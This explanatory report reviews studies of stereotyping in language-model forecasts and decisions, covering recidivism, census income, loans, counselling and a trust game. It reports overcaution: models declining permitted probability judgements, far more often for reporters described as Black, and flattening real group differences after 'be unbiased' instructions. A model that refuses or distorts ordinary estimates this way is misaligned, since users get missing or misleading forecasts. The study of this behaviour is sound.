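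A ratio above 1 is weak evidence of stereotyping, because even well-calibrated forecasts usually produce more false positives in a group with more recorded rearrests. The rise from 1.5 to 2.21 is better evidence, since the defendants were the same both times. But the model had seen examples from Broward County and may have learned the link between race and rearrest there from them. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that both the examples and the training text contributed. The models are now mainly of historical interest.

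### Models, people and COMPAS on the same defendants

Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, ran a fuller comparison using GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo. They took 1,000 of the Broward County defendants, for whom an earlier experiment had collected yes-or-no predictions from members of the public. The models got the same descriptions as the people had, covering age, sex, the charge and past convictions, and were also asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years.

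About 48% of the defendants were rearrested. The public and COMPAS predicted reoffending at close to the true rate, but all three models answered "yes" too often for every racial group. The excess was largest for Hispanic defendants, followed by white and then Black defendants. If the models had simply applied a stereotype of Black people as criminals, the excess should have been largest for Black defendants. Black defendants still received almost 50% more "yes" answers than either of the other groups, partly because more of them were rearrested.

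A general tendency to answer "yes" could explain part of this order. If a model answers "yes" for 60% of the people in every group, it overestimates rearrest by 10 percentage points in a group where 50% are rearrested and by 20 points in a group where 40% are. The group with the highest rearrest rate, here Black defendants, would then have the smallest overestimate.

The models could also have answered "yes" too often without overestimating anyone's risk. A forecaster who knows each defendant's exact risk but can only answer "yes" or "no" will answer "yes" for every defendant with a 60% risk, although four in ten of them will not be rearrested. A second problem is that the question was about crimes, while the records cover only arrests. Asking for the probability of a new arrest would have avoided both problems.

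Mallari and colleagues ran every test with and without the defendant's race, and found no clear pattern in its effect. Naming race made GPT-4o and Llama more accurate for Hispanic defendants but Mistral less accurate. In contrast, Ganguli and colleagues had earlier found no significant change in accuracy overall, though they did not report Hispanic defendants separately.

The models' answers matched the public's 83% to 87% of the time but matched COMPAS's only 60% to 67% of the time. When the prompt included the defendant's COMPAS score, the models became more accurate, and their share of "yes" answers fell below the true rate in every group. A COMPAS score is a number about the person, like the chess rating in the study by Salinas and colleagues.

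Mallari and colleagues also tested prompts with a photo of a person who matched the defendant's race and sex. The models answered "yes" less often, but a placeholder image with nobody in it had much the same effect, so the race of the person in the photo was not the main cause. The researchers attribute the change to the presence of an image. However, they also told the model that it was a judge in the prompts with images, but not in those without, so the role may have caused some of the change.

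The other change was an instruction to ignore protected characteristics because discrimination is illegal. It came from *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, in which Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested it on a Claude model making decisions about invented people. According to Cruz and colleagues, minorities in those tests had a better chance of a small business loan, and older people had a worse one. In forecasts of rearrest, the instruction left GPT-4o's accuracy mostly unchanged or improved. It made Llama answer "yes" so rarely that its accuracy fell for almost every group, and it made Mistral more accurate for white defendants and less accurate for Black ones.

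### Income and employment in census records

Cruz and colleagues asked language models for probabilities that they could check against real outcomes. Their software, folktexts, turns the answers of about 3.2 million people in a US census survey into short texts. For the income task, the prompt lists ten facts about a person, including age, sex, race and place of birth. The score is either a number in the model's answer or is calculated from the token probabilities of two options. For example, if the probabilities are 0.6 for "above $50,000" and 0.2 for "below $50,000", the score is 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

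The researchers measured calibration by sorting the scores into ten bands. In each band they compared the average score with the share of people who had the outcome, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more people. If a band's average score is 80% and 60% of its people had the outcome, the error for that band is 0.20. The table gives the overall error for four of the instruction-tuned models and for XGBoost, a standard statistical method trained on the census data.

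| Model | Income, from options | Income, stated number | Employment, from options | Employment, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Yi 34B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| XGBoost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Before instruction tuning, models gave nearly everyone a score close to 50%, which understates how well the facts about a person predict the outcome. Afterwards, many of their scores were close to 0% or 100%. Llama 3 70B went from slightly under-confident to 22 points over-confident, although it ranked people by income equally well before and after. In an audit of group differences, if a model pushes scores above 50% towards 100% and scores below 50% towards 0%, a small difference between two groups on either side of 50% will look much larger, even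 if the model has no bias specific to those groups.

A poorly calibrated model can still be good at ranking people by how likely they are to have an outcome. Given one person with a job and one without, Llama 3 70B gave the employed person a higher stated probability of having a job 88% of the time, compared with 91% for XGBoost. For some outcomes, the language models' rankings were little better than guessing. One was whether a person had moved house in the past year, for which XGBoost ranked 74% of pairs correctly.

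### Income scores by race

Cruz and colleagues also checked calibration within racial groups. They highlight the two models with the largest differences, the instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B. Mixtral's forecasts were on average 17 points lower for Black people than for Asian people with the same true chance of a high income, and Yi's were 13 points lower.

This result means that the two models gave too much weight to race or to something associated with it, such as place of birth. Accurate knowledge of group differences can't produce it, because the comparison is between people whose true chances are equal. Ignoring race would produce the opposite error. Asian workers earn more on average than Black workers in the United States, so if a model gave people the same score regardless of race, more of the Asian people with that score would turn out to have high incomes. Among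 people equally likely to have high incomes, Asian people would then have the lower scores.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a stereotype-consistent departure in a forecast of a social outcome. It is still weaker evidence than the swapped-rate design would give, because the researchers did not change a person's race while keeping the other nine facts the same. None of the other models had such striking gaps. Some models without instruction tuning scored Black people too high, which would happen if a model made too little use of race and the facts associated with it. All 17 models date from 2024 or earlier.

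The employment task is to predict whether a person has a job, not whether they will lose one. Retired people and students count as not employed, though most of them have not recently been dismissed. A model could therefore be perfectly calibrated on this task and still be unable to predict which workers are about to lose their jobs. The yearly rates of 12% and 8% in the job-loss example describe a different outcome, which would need its own audit.

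### Forecasts from whole life histories

Life histories contain more facts about a person than a census record, which describes one moment, so in principle they leave less room for a stereotype. Satish, Hafner and colleagues, in *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, turned Dutch government records on 6 million people into texts they call "books of life". They used these to train an open model, Cruijff, to predict who would have a child. Cruijff did better than a simple benchmark based on demographic facts, and better still when the books included predictions from a conventional statistical model.

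*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The competition scored models on F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted, and has a maximum of 1. Using government records, a language model trained on life histories written as text scored 0.57, just below the best conventional model's 0.59. The conventional model identified 64% of the people who had a child, but 45% of the people it predicted would have one did not.

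The best model in a separate survey-based contest scored 0.76, with data on only 987 people whose outcomes were known. The survey had asked people whether they wanted a child. Their answers, which government records could not supply, were more useful for prediction than decades of those records on millions of people.

A logistic regression that used only age, sex, education, existing children and whether the person had a partner got an F1 score of 0.19 on the government records. That score understates how useful demographic facts are, because the regression predicted a birth only when the probability exceeded 50%, and few people reach that level when 15% of the population has a child. Several teams chose a lower cut-off to raise their score. F1 measures yes-or-no predictions, so a model with well-calibrated probabilities can do badly on it.

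These scores pool everyone together, so we can't tell from them whether a model was less accurate for one group or exaggerated the difference between two. The limits on accuracy still matter for group forecasts, because when the facts about a person leave a lot of uncertainty, Bayes' rule keeps the forecast close to the group's base rate. Any error in the model's estimate of that rate then carries over almost fully into its forecast.

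### Does a model trained on real lives repeat stereotypes?

In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) examined differences between groups. They trained Mistral Small 3.1, an open language model, on the life histories of about 52,000 people in a long-running German household survey, then tested it on 13,000 others. Given the first part of a person's history, the model predicted the next event correctly 62% of the time, compared with 58% for XGBoost. When the prediction also had to get the person's age at the event right, the gap widened to 35% against 15%.

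The researchers also asked the model to fill in people's incomes from their sex, age and life events. Its figures reproduced several well-documented differences. Graduates' incomes rose faster than other people's. Women's incomes dropped sharply after the birth of a child and recovered slowly, while men's kept rising.

Liu and colleagues stress that nobody gave the model a rule linking sex or motherhood to pay. But it was trained on real incomes, with each person's sex stated, so it could have learned the gap from those data. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the gap came from the survey and how much from the model's original training text. Comparing the predicted gap with the gap in the recorded incomes of the people held back for testing would help answer this. If the predicted gap were wider, the model would be exaggerating a real difference, wherever it had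 learned to do so.

LifeSentence is closer than the census task to a forecast of job loss, because the end of a job is one of its 20 event types and its histories include periods of unemployment. But people also leave jobs to retire, study or take better ones, and the group comparisons concern income. It has no events for arrest or conviction. It also produces one future for each person instead of probabilities, so researchers can't check its calibration.

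### Life satisfaction in recent models

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) tested the newest models in this group of studies. It gave six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the profiles of people who had answered an international survey. The models had to predict each person's most likely answer, from 1 to 10, when asked how satisfied they were with their life. The predictions largely kept the pattern across socioeconomic groups but varied much less than real people's answers, partly because the models were asked for the most likely answer.

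The combination also shows how a group can appear to matter too much even when the model gets the difference between groups right. Suppose two groups of equal size, one poorer and one richer, give average answers of 6 and 7. If the standard deviation (a measure of spread) within each group is 2, income group explains about 6% of the variation. If a model keeps the same averages but reduces the standard deviation within each group to 0.5, income group explains 50%. Similarly, a high share on the measure that Chen and colleagues used for political views can mean that the model made the groups too different, which is an error in the group forecast, or only that it made the people within each group too alike, which is not.

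### Loans: the gap changes direction

Lending studies mostly have models make decisions rather than forecasts. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) told five open models from mid-2024 to act as loan officers. In the simplest version, a Black or white man with a given credit score walks into a bank, and the model decides whether to approve a loan or what interest rate to offer.

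At poor credit scores (below 600), Mistral 7B generally quoted the Black man a higher interest rate but was also more confident that the bank should approve his loan. If the model associated Black borrowers with more frequent default, that would explain the higher rate, but it should also have made the model less confident about approval. Both gaps shrank at better scores.

For a more realistic test, the researchers created 197 mortgage applicants and compared the interest rates each model set when the prompt described them as Black and when it described them as white. The table gives the average difference in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), where a positive number means a higher rate for the Black applicant. The percentages are the share of applicants whose rate depended on race.

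| Model | Credit score and race only | With income, debts and loan details |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +59 (36%) | +5 (22%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +13 (16%) | +32 (17%) |
| Mistral 7B | +20 (51%) | +14 (23%) |
| Command R | −97 (89%) | +23 (35%) |
| Command R+ | +10 (54%) | +16 (42%) |

With the full details, all five models charged Black applicants more on average. Cook and Kazinnik cite research in which minority borrowers in the United States paid about 7 to 8 basis points more than others with similar observable risk. Adding details usually reduced the number of applicants affected, but it didn't always reduce the average gap, which more than doubled for Llama 3.1 70B. Command R went from charging Black applicants much less to charging them more.

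When the prompt gave only the applicant's credit score and race, the gap between Mistral's interest rates for Black and white applicants also depended on the loan officer's race. With a white officer, the rates for Black applicants were 31 basis points higher than for white applicants. With a Black officer, they were 37 points lower, and with a Latino officer, the difference was 1 point. An applicant's risk of default does not depend on who reads the application, so the model can't have based its rates on a fixed estimate of that risk. It may have been imitating the behavior it associated with each officer's race.

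Cook and Kazinnik see signs that the models have something like a dislike of one group, beyond a statistical belief about risk. But the reversals are evidence against both a consistent dislike and a consistent belief. Asking the same models for each applicant's probability of default would help separate the two explanations. If the forecasts were equal but the interest rates differed, the bias would lie in the lending decision.

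### Equal approvals, different internals

Another mortgage study, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), found no visible difference by race. It used 1,500 pairs of applications that were identical except for a name typical of Black or white Americans. Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open model, approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10. So few disagreements rule out an overall gap of even 1 percentage point. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B also treated the names equally.

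This is a strong null result for those models and that prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran also found no significant racial gaps in loan and job applications with newer commercial models. Cook and Kazinnik, who also tested Llama 3.1 8B, found that it set different interest rates for 22% of applicants even with full details, though the average gap was only 5 basis points. The results may differ because an explicit label is a stronger signal than a name, and because a small shift can change an interest rate without changing an approval.

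Tripathy and Buckmann then looked at Gemma's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. They subtracted the activations for each white-name application from those for the matching Black-name application and averaged the results over all pairs. This average difference grew from layer to layer, then nearly vanished in the last one, just before the answer. The names therefore changed Gemma's internal computation, although its decisions were the same.

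To test whether that difference could affect decisions, they multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the numbers for applications with white names that Gemma had approved. Doing this in the middle layers turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Subtracting the same difference from refused applications with Black names rarely led to an approval. In Qwen, by contrast, the interventions were most effective on applications with Black names.

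The researchers conclude that the models suppress biased associations without removing them. The flipped decisions are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because multiplying an average difference by 40 creates a far bigger disturbance than any name does. As a check, the researchers repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group and saw much less effect. But those differences were much smaller, so the same multiplier produced a smaller disturbance. A fair check would scale both sets of differences to the same size.

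In their other experiments, an automated search found instructions that never mentioned race but led Gemma to approve 38% of new applications with white names and only 10% of those with Black names. The least successful of the four searches found instructions that gave rates of 20% and 18%. A model that approves both groups equally under one prompt may therefore not do so under another, which matters to a bank that writes its own instructions. Gemma was not asked to forecast defaults in either experiment, so the results don't show that it would predict a higher default rate for Black borrowers.

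### School counselling: vague descriptions and concrete figures

In the largest experiment on how individual facts change the effect of a label, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to act as school counsellors. The study, *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini Flash 3.5 and two DeepSeek v3.2 models. The researchers wrote 15 versions of each of 900 short student descriptions. One version called the person "a student", and the others added a race and sex, an income level or an immigrant background. The models chose one of four options, which the researchers scored from 1 to 4.

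Some questions were about decisions, such as how severely to punish a student, while others were closer to forecasts, such as how likely the student was to succeed, or whether the student was heading for a service job or a professional career. All three graduation-planning questions were about the student's prospects or potential. On these questions, when the prompt contained no other information about the student, low-income students scored 0.59 points below "a student" and affluent students scored 0.39 points above.

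An accurate forecaster would also show a gap in that direction, since children from richer families more often enter professional careers. We can't judge whether the gap is the right size, because no statistic corresponds to 0.59 points on this scale. The same difference is harder to excuse in a recommendation, because a counsellor who steers a student away from university on the grounds that poor students seldom go there helps make the forecast come true.

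Race had less consistent effects. With minimal information, Asian girls and African American girls both scored about 0.4 points above "a student" in college counselling. The result for Asian girls fits a common stereotype, but the result for African American girls is contrary to the low expectations that research has found among teachers. Hispanic boys scored 0.28 points lower on whether they belonged in a gifted programme. Overall, 111 of the 756 comparisons were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

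Answers differed from those for "a student" by an average of 0.19 points, ignoring direction, when descriptions were vague, and by 0.07 when they gave concrete figures such as grades and attendance. A difference of 0.19 is equivalent to 19 answers in 100 moving by one option. For income and class labels, the average difference fell from 0.31 with no information to 0.08 when the prompt described a student with middling grades. Middling grades leave room for answers to move in both directions, whereas very good or very bad grades could narrow the gap simply by pushing every answer to the end of the scale.

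An accurate forecaster would also rely less on a student's family income after seeing the grades, because grades provide some of the same information. So the smaller gap doesn't by itself prove that the larger one was a mistake, but it does agree with what Salinas and colleagues found when they added numbers to their prompts.

The strangest answers came from vague, negative descriptions, such as one that called the student inconsistent and sometimes disengaged. Nearly every labelled group scored higher than "a student" with the same description. African American boys gained 0.56 points on suitability for gifted programmes and Asian girls gained 0.52, although stereotypes about the two groups' academic ability are opposites. The models seem to have given criticism less weight when the prompt mentioned the student's background.

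## Why do models sometimes refuse to use group information or lean the other way?

Developers train language models not to judge people by race, sex or religion. Ideally, a trained model would weigh the rest of the evidence and give group membership only the weight it deserves. But a model can also avoid looking biased by declining to judge, by giving every group the same answer, or by favouring the group that is usually disadvantaged. This report has already described some models that called a Black child and a white child equally likely to become obese, condemned a person who relied on base rates, or charged Black borrowers less. If the group's base rate is relevant, an answer that ignores it departs from the warranted forecast, just as a stereotyped answer does. It is unknown how often models do this when the prompt states a group's base rate, so the evidence has to come from related tasks.

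### Trusting a stranger's report

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, measured declines with a game. One urn contains mostly red chips, and another contains the same proportion of blue chips. The model learns the proportions and how likely each urn was to be chosen, sees one chip from the chosen urn, and estimates the probability that the chip came from the mostly red urn. Another participant then draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour. The model can't check the report, so it rates the reporter's reliability from 0 to 1 before updating its estimate.

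Bayes' rule gives exactly how much a report should change an estimate for any stated reliability. Suppose that 70% of the chips in the red urn and 30% of those in the blue urn are red, and that the reporter tells the truth 80% of the time. The probability of hearing "red" is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 with the red urn and 0.38 with the blue one. The likelihood ratio is 1.63, which raises a 50% estimate to 62%. If the model sets the reliability at 50%, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the report doesn't change the estimate.

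Arnold and colleagues counted a reliability of exactly 0.5 as the model declining. At most 1.4% of any model's answers fell just above that, between 0.5 and 0.6, so declining seems to be a separate response rather than extreme distrust.

The study tested whether the reliability a model states for a reporter changes when only the description of the reporter changes. It ran ten configurations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic through 30 sessions with each of 22 descriptions, such as "another participant" or "a Black male professor", for a total of 6,600 sessions in English. The reports were true 80% of the time, but the models didn't know that, so there was no single correct answer.

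The gap was widest for GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning effort. It declined to assess 46% of the reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When it did assess them, it gave the Black reporters slightly higher trust scores, 0.85 compared with 0.81 for the white reporters.

### How a gap can disappear from the average

A decline lowers the reliability a reporter receives to 0.5. The average over all sessions is therefore:

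average trust = trust when assessed − share declined × (trust when assessed − 0.5)

For Luna, this gives 0.85 − 0.46 × 0.35 = 0.69 for Black reporters and 0.81 − 0.09 × 0.31 = 0.78 for white ones. The gap between the two averages has two parts:

gap in average trust = gap in trust when assessed − gap in loss through declines

Here it is 0.04 − 0.13 = −0.09. The extra trust offsets part of the loss and, in one comparison, all of it. Luna declined to assess the Black male professor 27% of the time and the white male professor 10% of the time, yet its average trust was 0.77 for both. The rest of this table follows from those figures.

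| | Black professor | White professor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share declined | 27% | 10% | 17 points |
| Trust when assessed | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Loss through declines | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Average trust | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 |

An audit of average trust would find no difference. An audit that discarded the declines would conclude that the model favours the Black professor. (With 30 sessions for each man, the difference in declines could be chance, but the arithmetic is the same for larger samples.)

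### Declines varied widely between models

| Configuration | Declined, Black | Declined, white | Trust when assessed, Black | Trust when assessed, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 34% | 13% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high effort | 30% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
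| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 15% | 13% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0% | 0% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The headline gap thus appeared in only one setting of one model. Terra declined requests about white reporters more often, and Haiku declined about three-quarters of requests for both groups. Opus never declined but leaned the other way, rating Black reporters as more credible on identical evidence. The tenth configuration, Claude Fable 5.1, often gave no answer because a safety filter blocked 66% of the requests about Black reporters and 41% of those about white reporters.

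A forecaster with no idea how honest a stranger is could defend declining to judge and answering 0.5. The models' most common explanation for declining was that they had no track record for the reporter, which was true. But it is much harder to defend declining five times as often for Black reporters as for white ones. The prompt had defined 0.5 as "no information", which might have encouraged declines. Without that definition, declines became rarer but the gap remained, at 27% for Black reporters and 3% for white ones.

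The models' explanations suggest that they learned to be careful about particular words. Luna mentioned the person's identity in 65% of the cases where it declined a reporter described as Black. It declined reporters described as "Indigenous" more often than those described by any other single race or nationality word, but mentioned identity in only 3% of those cases. In Spanish, the OpenAI models' explanations mentioned identity in 70% of declines for "afrodescendiente" and in none for "negro", although both words describe Black people.

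### Warnings made the gap worse

Arnold and colleagues tested two instructions of the kind someone would probably try in order to fix these declines. The first warned Luna, at low effort, that the reporter's statements "are not always accurate". The trust it assigned to the reporters it assessed fell only from 0.83 to 0.77, but its declines rose from 34% to 72% for Black reporters and from 13% to 37% for white ones. The second told the model to treat the description as irrelevant and to assess everyone alike. Its decline rate then ranged from 63% to 93% across the groups, including reporters with no description.

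Feedback worked better. In a longer version of the game, the same reporter made twelve reports, and the researchers scored the model's stated reliability each time:

score = 1 − (stated reliability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. When 80% of reports are true, always answering 0.8 earns 0.84 points a round on average and always answering 0.5 earns 0.75, so declining by answering 0.5 lowers the average score.

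With the score alone, and no word on which reports were true, Luna declined almost every reporter in the first round and stayed at 0.5 throughout. When it was told after each round which reports were true, its average rose from 0.51 to 0.76, with almost no difference between Black and white reporters. Its answers followed Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates reliability as (true reports + 1) / (all reports + 2). The rule gives 0.5 before the first report and 0.75 after eight true reports out of ten. In four of the five configurations that played this version, the racial gap in trust fell below 0.02 by the last rounds. Opus got there by lowering its estimates, which started at 0.90 for the Black reporter and 0.82 for the white one.

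This remedy depends on fast, repeated feedback about the same person. A lender who asks a model for a borrower's risk of losing their job this year has no such feedback and must wait a year to learn the outcome. Scoring the model on many past borrowers might work instead, but the experiment doesn't test that.

### Can models tell when groups really differ?

Refusals are easier to detect than answers that treat groups as alike when they aren't. Wang and colleagues found that most fairness tests count any group difference as bias, so they wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions that also penalise ignoring real differences. They distinguish between factual, value-based and association-based questions.

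A factual question might ask which social group is overrepresented in an occupation. Value-based questions, such as whether employers should make a special effort to recruit one of two groups, have an answer key that depends on a stated moral position, which a reader may reject. In an association-based test, a model might have to complete the sentence "The woman worked as" without being told whether to describe the world as it is or as it ought to be. Wang and colleagues left association-based questions out of their test because nobody can say what the right answer is.

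In half of the questions the right answer names one group, and in the other half it treats the groups alike. The first score, difference awareness, is the share of the first half that the model answers correctly. The second, contextual awareness, measures whether the model distinguishes between groups only when it should. If a model correctly names a group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where it should, and wrongly names one in 200 of the 1,000 where it shouldn't, its difference awareness is 600 / 1,000, or 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600 / (600 + 200), or 0.75.

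The ten models, all from 2024, belonged to the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 families. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on either of the new measures. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

Instructions to be unbiased lowered models' difference awareness in almost every case. The effect was larger on value-based questions, but the instructions also turned correct factual answers into wrong ones. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say neither sex was.

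Arnold and colleagues attribute the declines in their game to training, but they didn't compare any model before and after it. Wang and colleagues made that comparison for five open models and found that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant improved both scores. Training may still teach models to avoid some group differences, but it doesn't make them ignore all of them.

### Missing ability or a shortcut?

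*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) argues that models can recognise group differences but replace a hard question with an easier one. On this account, models fall back on equal treatment because it is difficult to decide whether a difference matters and what follows from it. As a remedy, the paper proposes first asking the model whether group membership is relevant, then asking the original question.

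In tests of ten models on the value-based questions, the two-stage method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. Some of those 28 included comparisons with prompts that contained worked examples. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna also show a drawback of the method.

| Question set | Groups differ, asked directly | Groups differ, two stages | All questions, asked directly | All questions, two stages |
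|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% | 42% | 57% | 69% |
| Offensive phrases | 27% | 44% | 60% | 69% |
| Affirmative action | 77% | 90% | 60% | 52% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 56% | 68% | 61% |

On affirmative action, the model got more questions right where groups should be treated differently, but fewer right overall. It had mostly replaced one blanket rule with another, since in the first stage it classified group membership as relevant in 97% of cases, compared with half in the answer key. Its accuracy on questions where groups should be treated alike fell from 44% to 14%.

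The researchers also replaced the model's first-stage judgement with the correct one or its opposite. On the offensive phrases, GPT-5.6 Luna got 44% of the differing cases right after a correct judgement and 43% after a wrong one. If recognising the difference had helped, the wrong judgement should have lowered accuracy much more. Zhang and colleagues therefore have good evidence that models can give group-specific answers more often than they do by default, but weaker evidence that models can identify when to do so.

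Their results confirm, on a recent model, that instructions to be unbiased can backfire. When they told GPT-5.6 Luna to avoid bias and stereotypes, its score on the differing cases about affirmative action fell from 77% to 5%.

They left out the factual questions because a wrong answer might only mean that the model lacked the fact. A prompt that states the base rate removes that problem, so it tests the shortcut more cleanly than either study did. Wang and colleagues' factual questions are also limited to which group has more of something, so a model that greatly exaggerates a real difference still gets full marks.

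### The conflict between accurate and varied answers

Some researchers think the fair way to answer a question about individuals is to choose at random. In *FACT-OR-FAIR*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a test around 19 American statistics, including unemployment, crime and diabetes rates. In their view, a model should be accurate when asked which group has the highest or lowest rate. When a question instead describes a situation, such as a security guard deciding which of four people is least likely to have been shoplifting, the model should spread its choices evenly over the groups.

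Huang and colleagues proved that a model can't do both on the same question. Suppose there are k options and the model picks the correct one with frequency a. The remaining 1 − a goes to the wrong options, and the answers are most varied when those share it equally. Entropy, a standard measure of how evenly answers are spread, then has this maximum on a scale from 0 to 1:

maximum variety = −[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a) / (k − 1))] / log k

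With four options, a model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time and can reach a variety of 1. The highest possible variety falls to 0.90 when the model is right half the time, 0.31 when it is right 90% of the time, and 0 when it is always right.

The proof is sound, but the conflict comes from forcing a choice. A forced choice can make a small difference look absolute, as it can in the survey questions about politics. In the job-loss example, a model that can answer with probabilities gives 12% and 8%, which is accurate and doesn't treat every member of A as someone who will lose their job.

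One version of the test comes close to stating a base rate. Before describing the situation, the prompt listed the races and sexes with the highest and lowest rates, but gave no figures. When asked who was most likely to have the outcome, the six models, all now old, chose someone of the highest-rate sex 66% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. They chose someone of the highest-rate race 44% to 53% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

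Huang and colleagues count this as a cognitive error because a group's higher crime rate doesn't make every member more likely to commit a crime. That is true once we know enough about the person. But a forecaster who knows little beyond the person's group should give a higher forecast when the group's rate is higher. If the statistic describes the outcome in question, the models' choices could equally be read as underusing it. We can't test either reading without a figure in the prompt or a probability in the answer.

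Models that ignore the supplied information can't safely rely on memory instead. On the direct questions, the six models identified the correct sex 84% to 97% of the time but the correct race only 40% to 55% of the time.

### What disappears when an audit drops refusals

Many audits delete refusals before calculating their results. Kashif, Sadek and Gunes (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, applied seven bias tests to answers from three models. One model refused North Korean prompts up to 2.15 times as often as American ones, but none of the tests detected this difference, even when the researchers included the refusals. In some tests, including them made the reported gap between nationalities smaller, because the tests scored a refusal as an unbiased answer.

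The groups that prompt the most refusals vary by task. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) found that, among harmful requests about religious groups, models most often refused those that mentioned Jews or Muslims. Protecting a group from abuse is a good reason to refuse such requests. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models on questions about people in photographs. One older model, Qwen2-VL, declined to answer for 51% of Asian people and 35% of Black people, while four of the six models almost never declined.

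Missing answers can also distort an estimate based on the remaining ones. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names. It gave no usable label for 75% of Black voters, 67.5% of white voters and 18% of Hispanic voters. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but Haiku's labels implied a gap of 10.3 years. The omitted voters accounted for 4.4 of the 6 extra years, because Haiku answered "unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters. Correcting for each race's share of missing labels wouldn't have fixed this, because the voters without labels differed from others of the same race.

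A model that refuses to answer may still prefer some groups to others. In ten older open models, *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) found group preferences that refusals had concealed. The paper defines fairness as choosing every group equally often, so its results show that the preferences exist, but not that they exaggerate any true rate.

### Declines and overcorrection in forecasts with stated rates

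Suppose a prompt gives job-loss rates of 12% for group A and 8% for group B, and a model answers 10% for both. If the forecasts are used to decide who gets help finding a new job, members of A are disadvantaged because the model understates their risk, even though its answers look impartial.

Now suppose the model answers 12% and 8% whenever it answers, but declines as often as Luna did in the urn game, for 46% of A and 9% of B. An audit of the completed forecasts would find no errors. The effect of the declines depends on what the user does about them. If an agency substitutes the overall rate of 10%, the average forecasts become 11.1% for A and 8.2% for B, and the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.9. If it skips people without a forecast, it will overlook nearly half of group A. An auditor should therefore count each group's declines and recalculate the results using whatever the user would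 do when the model declines.

An open refusal can still be the right response, for example where the law forbids using group membership. With a refusal, the user at least knows that they have no forecast, whereas a figure of 10% for a member of A looks like a real estimate.

Favouring a group can be the hardest error to see because it can cancel exaggeration, just as Luna's extra trust cancelled its declines. Suppose a model doubles the stated difference in log-odds but also shifts its answers in favour of A by 0.45. With the original rates, its gap is 2 × 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.45, which is correct. After the auditor swaps the rates, the gap should be −0.45 but is −1.35. That corresponds to answers of about 5% for A and 18% for B, when the stated rates are 8% and 12%.

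## Can forecasts be both calibrated and fair across groups?

When two groups have different base rates, no realistic set of forecasts can meet every common standard of fairness. If a 10% forecast means the same thing in both groups, people in the higher-rate group will usually get higher forecasts, including those who never have the outcome. The conflict is mathematical, so better training can't remove it, and anyone who uses forecasts has to decide which standard matters most. But the conflict doesn't excuse stereotyping. In the job-loss example, forecasts that exaggerate the difference between the groups do worse than accurate ones on all of the conflicting standards.

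### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a score of 5 or more as a flag for higher risk and compares the flags with arrest records for the next two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
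| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
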